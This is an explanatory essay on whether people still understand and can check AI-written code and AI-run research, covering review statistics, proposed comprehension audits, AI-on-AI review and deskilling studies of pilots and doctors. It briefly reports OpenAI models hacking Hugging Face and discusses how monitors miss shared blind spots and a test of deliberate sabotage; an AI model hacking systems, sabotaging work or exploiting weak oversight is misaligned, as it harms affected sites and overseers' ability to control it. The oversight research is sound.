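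A larger and more recent survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), found both problems among 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code. But 69% reported being outpaced, agreeing that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code. The survey also found that 51% had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and that 50% sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

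Agents also take actions that may leave no trace in the code, such as running commands or reading files that contain passwords. Among the respondents who reviewed code carefully, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The sample was not representative, and Wu and colleagues discarded about two-thirds of the responses, many because people had finished suspiciously fast.

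*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that, in records of real projects, human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. This could mean that they are more careful with AI-written code, or that it has more problems. Records from open-source AI projects are similarly hard to interpret, because they may show whether anyone reviewed a change, but not how well.

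None of these workplace studies measured how many errors got past the reviewers. The experiments did, but their results could overstate or understate how well reviewers do at work. Dissanayake and colleagues' agent made a mistake in four of the six tasks, which should have kept participants alert. A good agent may go weeks without a serious error, and if attention really fades after one correct answer, reviewers at work could do worse than the participants did. But they could also do better, because professionals are responsible for their code, usually know the project well, and may have colleagues and years of accumulated tests to help them.

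### Matching the remedy to the problem

Reviewers who don't examine the code need a reason to slow down and enough time to do so. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses *cognitive forcing functions*, steps that make someone think before relying on a quick impression. For example, a review tool could require programmers to predict what the code will do on an unusual input before approving it. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, such steps reduced overreliance on AI, but participants disliked them. Experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past them. If managers add these steps but keep an impossible deadline, reviewers may have even less time to think about the riskiest changes.

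A team could also plant known defects among an agent's changes, since participants checked better once they knew that some code had failed. If the effect of a warning fades after one success, the team would have to plant defects often. Reviewers who can't keep up would probably benefit more from smaller changes and more paid time for review. Wu and colleagues advise managers to count supervision as part of the work, even when agents reduce the overall workload.

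These measures do little for someone who can't recognise the error. Giving participants explanations brought no overall improvement in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgments than good ones, and left participants more confident than no explanation did.

Teams might instead ask another AI system to review the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with planted bugs. AI reviewers caught from none to all of the bugs, depending on the model and how much specialist knowledge the bug required. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In one experiment, the AI missed this error in all five reviews, questioning an assumption about sorting but declaring the function correct. In the project records mentioned above, developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions and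 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions, though a suggestion can be correct but not worth adopting.

A more dependable remedy is to have someone who knows that part of the software do the review, as long as there are still people who know it. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they sometimes work without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that programmers may also be able to learn while using AI, if they do more of the debugging themselves and ask the AI to explain concepts.

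People can also reduce the skill needed to review code by writing precise tests before the agent starts. For the class schedule, someone could specify that a class ending at 10 and another starting at 10 must stay separate. A test for this checks that requirement independently, and even a beginner can see the faulty code fail it. The person writing the test needs to know how the schedule should work, but doesn't need to program as well as the agent.

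It is hard for programmers to know which tests to write, because they don't know in advance what an agent will get wrong. In the experiments with AI reviewers, the researchers could aim each test at a bug they had planted. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools could highlight requirements that nobody has tested yet. In the billing task, such a tool could have pointed to refunds, and the participant would only have had to try one.

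## Human understanding of AI-run research at AI companies

At AI companies, agents write some of the code used to build the next generation of agents. An error in that code can cause a flaw in the trained model, which may be hard to find and expensive to fix because the company might have to retrain the model. The companies are moving towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Kaplan writes that developers must not let this happen without human oversight, because they are still unsure how to make such systems behave as intended.

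Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each released figures on how much of their work AI now does. These figures measure how much AI produced or how often a person stepped in, not whether anyone understood the result.

### How much of the work AI does

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is a share of lines of code, so two hundred lines of routine settings count for more than a ten-line change to how a model learns.

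The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But an engineer would need about eight times as long to read all of that code as carefully as in 2024.

Engineers can sometimes check AI work without reading all of it. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. Anyone can confirm the improvement by counting errors before and after, without understanding the fixes, but the count wouldn't show whether a fix broke something else.

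The speedup in the research itself is harder to estimate. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent estimated that AI had quadrupled their output, though Anthropic expects the true effect was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey at the company for its sample size and the framing of its questions. The safety group Redwood Research argued in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

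METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on measured progress rather than opinions. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

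Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of the share of research and development that Claude *leads*. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person can do all three without understanding the work.

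The index gives more weight to tasks that take more human working time. If Claude led ten one-hour tasks and people led one thirty-hour task, Claude would have led ten of the eleven tasks but only 25% of the work. Some of the ratings used in the index come from Claude.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. In a November follow-up, OpenAI put the October average at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, or nearly 46 hours. A researcher who spent an entire workday checking this activity would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it, though agents may spend some of those hours waiting for programs to finish.

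According to The Rundown AI's report on the November follow-up, agents' success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers were delegating different tasks by October, so they may have become better at choosing what to hand over.

Agents' performance varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in TechRadar that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

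These success rates depend on who or what judges success. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may include much of the work that people would also find hard to judge. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An intervention shows that someone was paying attention, but not whether they understood the code or just saw that the program had crashed.

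Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said this year that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it, as Bodkin and colleagues note. An engineer can approve a change after studying every line or after only seeing that the tests pass, so an approval doesn't show how closely the engineer read the code.

### What staff say about reading code

Some employees say they have stopped reading the code. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon wrote this year that "we have really no choice but to ask another astra" to read the first one's output. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, has written that researchers are losing real ownership of such work.

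Anthropic quotes an employee who had written no code for about five months. Another said they felt superfluous on good days and lost when everything broke: "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore."

In July, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, said the company was at a stage of AI adoption where people managing agents step in only when something needs their attention. He said it was moving towards a stage where agents start most of the work themselves and hundreds or thousands of them run at once.

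Testimony from a handful of people can't show how common their experience is. Anthropic chose its quotations from internal discussions, and employees of AI companies may exaggerate how much their models do because it makes the models look impressive. But these people have seen the work firsthand, and admitting that they don't understand their own projects doesn't obviously make them look good.

### Review comments in open-source AI projects

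Outsiders can't watch engineers review code inside these companies, so Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. In such projects, a programmer proposes a change, and others can comment on particular lines before someone merges it.

Many AI tools leave a mark, such as a footer naming the tool. Bodkin and colleagues found such marks in 17% of the changes that people and agents proposed in the second quarter of 2026, and in none of those from early 2024. They counted a merged change as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. The figures below come from their monthly totals and exclude accounts that submit changes in bulk.

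| Merged changes | Share reviewed by a person | Lines per reviewed change | Comments per reviewed change | Comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 78% | 366 | 1.45 | 3.96 |
| June 2026, no AI mark | 79% | 603 | 1.10 | 1.82 |
| June 2026, AI mark | 71% | 772 | 1.11 | 1.44 |

People reviewed about the same share of changes without an AI mark as before, but comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate. Tracking only the share reviewed would have missed that drop. For AI-marked changes, comments per thousand lines fell to 36%.

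Most of the fall came from longer changes. Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each change, whether or not it had an AI mark. But unmarked changes had become 65% longer, and AI-marked ones were more than twice as long as the typical change of early 2024.

One possible explanation is that reviewers are spreading the same amount of attention over more code. Bodkin and colleagues tracked 337 regular contributors, and the median contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. If the number of comments had stayed constant, the rate per line would have fallen to 1/2.83, or about 35%, of its earlier level, which is very close to the 36% for AI-marked changes. The same calculation gives 33% for contributors who used detectable AI and 43% for those who didn't, which is also close to the pattern in the comments.

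The match is only suggestive. The growth figure describes a median contributor, while the comment rates pool all reviewed changes, including those by thousands of other people. The growth figure also has a wide 95% interval, from 2.10 to 3.64, so the prediction under constant attention ranges from 27% to 48%.

The pooled totals are also inconsistent with constant attention. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, comments on reviewed changes roughly doubled, while the amount of reviewed code more than quadrupled. The numbers of active projects and contributors also grew, so the attention each reviewer gave could have risen or fallen.

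Other features of the data make it hard to isolate the effect of AI:

- The marks reveal only some AI use. Programmers can paste in code from a chatbot or use a tool that leaves no trace, so the unmarked group contains an unknown amount of AI-written code.
- The line counts include files that programs generate automatically, which reviewers would normally skip. More such files would lower the comment rate even if people read everything else with the same care.
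- Comments on unmarked changes had already fallen to 72% of the early rate in October 2025, when AI marks appeared on only about 3% of changes. Hidden AI use might explain this, but so might an unrelated trend.
- Someone can read code closely and have nothing to say about it. If automatic tools now catch the small mistakes first, people will leave fewer comments without paying less attention.

Comment rates also fell among the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter of the study, to 36% for AI-marked changes and 52% for others, so changes in which projects were active don't explain the whole decline. The finding that people reviewed a smaller share of AI-marked changes than of others is less certain, because the gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of core contributors.

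The accounts with the least review were the 42 that merged 300 or more changes in at least one quarter. Their share of all merged changes grew from about 5% to 15%, and by June people reviewed only about 20% of the changes these accounts merged. Bodkin and colleagues defined this group by volume alone, so some of the accounts may run ordinary automation that doesn't use AI.

Review inside an AI company could be better or worse than this. A company can pay people to read code, which many open-source projects can't, but its staff work under more pressure to release the next model.

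### Asking people to explain their work

Comments are at best an indirect sign of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly with *comprehension audits*, which resemble the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. An auditor, preferably from outside the company, picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns. The work may include hundreds of code changes from hundreds of agents. The auditor studies it without telling the people responsible, then calls them to a meeting at short notice.

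They spend up to about ninety minutes explaining what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers. Somebody present must understand each important part, but no single person has to know everything. They need to know the design and the code thoroughly, and the results well. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often nobody in the field can.

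If the team fails, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release, and the company would have to withdraw what it had already released. The team can appeal to a review board.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case. A team has built a system, mostly with coding agents, that tries many ways of training a model and automatically passes on the best result. The team leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the leader replies that the system excludes it. A colleague opens the code and finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that crashed could therefore beat runs that finished, and nobody present knows whether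 this has happened. The team fails, although people had reviewed every change and all the automatic tests had passed.

In their other invented case, a test score swings by six points and an engineer repeats the test without finding out why. The engineer can describe the possible causes and the reason for moving on, but can't justify discarding the first result. The team still passes the audit, with advice to be more rigorous, because the audit is meant to detect people who don't understand their work, not everyone who makes a poor scientific decision.

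#### How many audits a company would need

Auditors could examine only a small sample. If a fraction f of all contributions would fail, and auditors pick n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With a failure rate of 25%, each audit has a 75% chance of passing. The chance that 17 in a row pass is 0.75^17, or less than 1%, so 17 audits have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Lower failure rates require many more audits.

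| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every one they meet. If they recognised only half, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and the chance of finding a failure in 17 audits would be about 90%. Even if auditors recognised every failure, a company that passed all 17 audits could still have a failure rate of up to about 16%, at the 95% confidence level.

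Random audits can therefore reveal that a company has lost track of much of its work, but they would probably miss one badly understood project among hundreds. Auditors could improve their chances of finding such a project by choosing riskier work, such as that of a team whose output has tripled while its review comments have dwindled. Bodkin and colleagues want some audits to remain random so that the results show a trend.

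They estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months (roughly 1,000 hours in total) and use about 150 hours of company staff time, or about seven hours per audit. This is a small expense for a company that spends thousands of dollars a day per researcher on agents, as OpenAI's median of $2,400 for October implies.

#### Objections to the audits

Staff could cram for an audit. Short notice makes this harder, as do follow-up questions about unusual cases, which someone who has only memorised an outline will struggle to answer. A capable engineer with two days' warning might still learn a lot. Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to look for records from the time of the decision, such as design notes, but an AI agent can write those too.

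Auditors could also be lenient with a company that pays them or can withdraw their access. Bodkin and colleagues favour mandatory audits in which the company doesn't choose the auditor. But few outsiders have the necessary expertise and few companies need it, so even auditors assigned by a regulator might depend on a handful of clients. Auditors also need to understand each contribution well enough to recognise a wrong answer about it, and they too could fall behind the technology.

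A more basic objection is that people may not need to understand work they can check another way. Mathematicians, for example, accepted the four colour theorem although nobody could repeat the computer's part of the proof by hand. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be good enough to replace human understanding, so companies should require understanding until somebody does. That reply is convincing where AI review is the only alternative to human understanding. Where an independent check exists, such as the error count for Claude's 800 fixes, a company could reasonably ask staff to understand the check thoroughly and the code less so.

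Companies would also have a commercial reason to weaken the rules, because a failed audit could delay a release while competitors carried on. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither has promised to have its staff examined. Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company, but there is some reason to expect a benefit. In a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

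### Poor AI research that people caught

There is also evidence that people can still recognise poor AI research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models in the November test met the standard for an employee. Epoch could judge this well because the tasks came from its own daily work. A company that gives an agent a new research question may have nobody as familiar with the work.

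The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners. Agents could update and speed up ageing scientific programs, but they couldn't judge whether the science was right, so much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying results. Researchers can at least check an updated program by running it and the old version on the same data and comparing the answers, which they can't do for a new experiment.

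Mistakes can also be found after publication. The Rundown AI reports that the day after OpenAI released its mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. This doesn't show whether a person or another AI system found the error, but OpenAI had published the arguments, so outsiders could examine them. AI companies keep much of their research on AI secret, so fewer people can find its mistakes.

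In the November interviews, OpenAI researchers complained about agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop" (careless, low-quality output). They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The complaints show that researchers noticed some of the bad work, but don't show how much they missed.

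AI does much better when people have fixed the goal and the scoring in advance. Anthropic regularly gives its models a small training program and asks them to make it run faster while still producing correct results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In a separate test, Claude agents made far more progress than two human researchers on an open safety problem. The scoring covered only a small version of the problem, so the researchers had to run another experiment to learn whether the winning method worked on full-sized models, and it didn't carry over cleanly.

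These results partly counter the worry that researchers are already unable to check AI's work. When agents fail at about half of the longer tasks, a researcher who accepts everything they produce will soon run into trouble, and so has good reason to check. Researchers will have less reason to check as agents improve, and the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues seemed to relax after a single success.

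### When AI reviews AI

If people can't read everything, companies can have AI read it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer examines each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can enter the codebase. The company ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website.

That is a real gain, because skilled engineers had missed those bugs. But the reviewer would still have missed two-thirds of the old bugs, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms it raised. The bugs also came from code that the company credits to its engineers. Claude may do worse at reviewing its own code, since whatever caused a mistake could also keep Claude from noticing it.

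Adding AI reviewers helps less when they share the author's misunderstandings. Suppose 100 changes each contain a bug, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of bugs, whatever their cause. Twenty get through. If a second reviewer catches 80% of those, four remain. Now suppose 25 of the 100 bugs come from a misunderstanding that the author and both reviewers share, so neither reviewer catches them. The first reviewer misses those 25 plus 15 of the other 75. The second reduces the total to 28, and adding more copies of the reviewer can't reduce it below 25.

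An independent check can't rely on the system that produced the work, so a second copy of the same model doesn't qualify, even in a fresh session. A model from another company is better to the extent that it makes different mistakes. A team can measure this overlap by planting bugs and counting how many both models miss. Bodkin and colleagues discuss an existing proposal in which a company would instruct an AI system to sabotage the company's experiments and see whether the usual oversight caught it.

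AI review is most useful when it produces something a person can test. If an AI reviewer reports that a program charges customers twice when they press a button twice, an engineer can press the button twice and see. This works whichever model found the problem, and even if the engineer couldn't have found it alone. Companies can therefore treat an AI reviewer's objections as leads for people to confirm. When the reviewer reports no problems, the engineer has nothing to test, so how far the company can rely on that approval depends on the reviewer's record on similar code.

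The companies also use AI to judge whether AI has succeeded. Anthropic's success rates for Claude Code sessions come from a Claude judge, which counted 76% of the most open-ended tasks as successes in May. Anthropic did look for bias in one related test, which compared researchers' next steps with Claude models' suggestions. At 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, a separate Claude judge rated the best model's suggestion better 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

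The judge evidently didn't favour Claude regardless of the facts. But it could see how each session had turned out, which makes mistakes easier to spot. A reviewer of new research doesn't yet know how the work will turn out.

Outside investigators face the same difficulty. After OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated. They used an estimated $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's own models and warned that relying on them could weaken the investigation, according to *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026). A model may not flag another model's behaviour as odd if it tends to behave the same way.

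Investigators in that position can read a random sample of the records themselves. Suppose an AI system has marked 100,000 records as harmless, and people read 400 of them and agree every time. They could be 95% confident that no more than about 750 of the records contain something harmful that the system missed. To find any such records, they would need to know what to search for or read many more.

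## Doctors and pilots who lose skill through automation

Engineers who review a coding agent's work rely on what they learned by writing code themselves, and that knowledge may fade once agents write it for them. Pilots and factory operators have worked with automation for decades, and doctors increasingly do. Research on these professions gives some idea of which skills fade and how much the loss matters.

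### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automating an industrial plant can make its operators' job harder. Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators, who have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

Skilled operators can bring a process to a new target level with a few smooth adjustments, while novices overshoot and have to keep correcting. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice after taking over, and may not know whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also mostly take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual.

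Knowledge also fades, because people remember best what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Many automated plants in Bainbridge's day were run by former manual operators, and she reported concern that later generations would lack that experience. Manual operators would also arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking control, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

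Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Some employers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge saw a deeper problem in asking operators to confirm the decisions of a computer that the company had installed because it decided better than they did. She called this "an impossible task". That description is fair when people can judge a decision only by making it again, but too strong when they have an independent check. For example, a pilot can see that an aircraft has left its assigned altitude without redoing the autopilot's calculations.

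She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, time on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so she also wanted operators to practise general problem-solving. Some operators apparently preferred manual control. At one plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

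### Which flying skills fade

Bainbridge drew on other people's experiments and did not measure how much skill operators lose. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation, down to flying by hand from basic instrument readings. The researchers counted how often the pilots strayed significantly from the right speed, altitude or course.

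The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*, Flight Safety Foundation).

This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to deteriorate too. But it isn't very reassuring, because pilots need to know where they are to notice that the automation is taking them off course. The study tested pilots only after years of flying with automation, so it can't show how much of their weakness came from losing skill.

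Casner and Schooler (2014) examined what pilots think about while automation flies the aircraft in *Thoughts in Flight*. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are commercial airliners too automated?*, pilots thought more about the overall flight when they had more automation, but their minds tended to wander when the flight was going smoothly and the system required no input.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

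During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any that turn up. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then had it on some days and off on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

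The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

The drop may have had other causes. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed them to see patients from the waiting list. These patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload might have left doctors tired or short of time. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose skill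 in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

The study's figures support that doubt. In the second period, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI, and they did nearly as many examinations in total as before, so lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. If AI helps at all, something had lowered the underlying rate in the examinations with AI too. A different mix of patients or a general drop in attention could have caused this.

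Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. That would be a loss of effort rather than skill, and doctors could recover from it quickly if they had a reason to, without the retraining that a loss of skill would require.

### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested how doctors perform after AI is taken away. Thirteen doctors each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, performing 5,013 colonoscopies in total. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

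| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change between the first and last phases in either group.

This makes lasting deskilling less likely but doesn't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Using AI might therefore reduce doctors' unaided performance only temporarily.

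A longer Japanese study measured doctors' performance while they continued to use AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 examinations, half of them with AI, at one centre over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors with high detection rates at the start continued to improve. They could have improved for other reasons over three years, so this doesn't show that AI helped them learn.

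Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that in the same data, doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI but only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggested that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so AI would have made little difference to finding them. They thought the groups probably differed in some way they hadn't measured. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the groups, so these data can't show which explanation is right.

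AI may affect beginners differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later examinations than those who had trained conventionally, but the study covered only six doctors.

### Accepting wrong advice

There is stronger evidence that AI can mislead doctors while they are using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several experiments on automation bias. In one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

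| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay credited to Stein and three AI tools, argues that automation bias is less dangerous among experts because they keep the skill to notice errors. Experience helped here, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The effect may be larger or smaller in a real clinic, where an error could harm a patient and the AI would be wrong much less often than in 12 of 40 cases.

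AI can also mislead people by failing to mark a problem. In another experiment, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the typical reader caught 71% when working alone but only 39% when using the AI.

People make similar mistakes with human advice. In one study, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Training doesn't fully prevent these mistakes. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately flawed suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

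### When the pair does worse than the AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This shortfall was modest, at 0.23 standard deviations.

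When people were better than the AI at a task, the pair tended to do better than either alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. When the AI was better, the pair tended to do worse than the AI alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On tasks that required a decision, the pair typically did worse than the better of the two did alone. Results were better when people created something, such as a text, but only about a tenth of the data came from such tasks.

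A stronger AI is hard to improve on. Suppose a doctor and an AI each diagnose 100 patients. Both are right on 70 and both are wrong on five. They disagree on the other 25, where the AI is right in 20 cases and the doctor in five, so the AI scores 90 and the doctor 75. If the doctor reviews the disagreements and picks the right answer in 18 of the 25, the pair scores 88. The doctor would have to pick correctly more than 20 times to beat the AI. As the AI improves, the doctor is right in fewer of the disagreements and has to be even better at recognising which ones, a task at which the chess programs that managed unequal teams also failed.

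Few of the experiments in the meta-analysis involved chatbots, because it only covered work published up to mid-2023. A later trial that Sánchez describes fits the pattern. Fifty doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little.

Newer results from breast screening are more favourable. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan. Their reading workload fell by 44%. The trial shows that AI helped the radiologists, but not whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group relied on AI alone.

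Sánchez suggests that the effort needed to check AI work explains the difference. A radiologist can quickly look again at a spot that AI has marked, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the fact that the factors of a number are easier to check than advice on pensions.

A human overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy on routine decisions may still be worth having, because they might prevent a rare disaster. Experiments with a few dozen ordinary cases wouldn't reveal that benefit.

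### Whether overseeing AI agents harms the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent repeatedly asks its user to approve its next step, the user gradually stops reading the requests closely. The user also does less of the underlying work, and so loses the knowledge needed to judge it.

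They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training will favour confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve without thought, even if nobody intends it.

The argument combines fatigue, which rest can cure, with a lasting loss of skill. The evidence for fatigue is good, and includes older experiments on attention and reports of programmers approving agents' actions without looking closely. The evidence for lasting loss is much weaker. None of the studies Mitchell and colleagues describe tests how well the same people catch agents' errors before and after months of supervising agents. The experiments on learning to program with AI mostly measured people's failure to gain new skills rather than the loss of skills they already had, and the colonoscopy results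 conflict.

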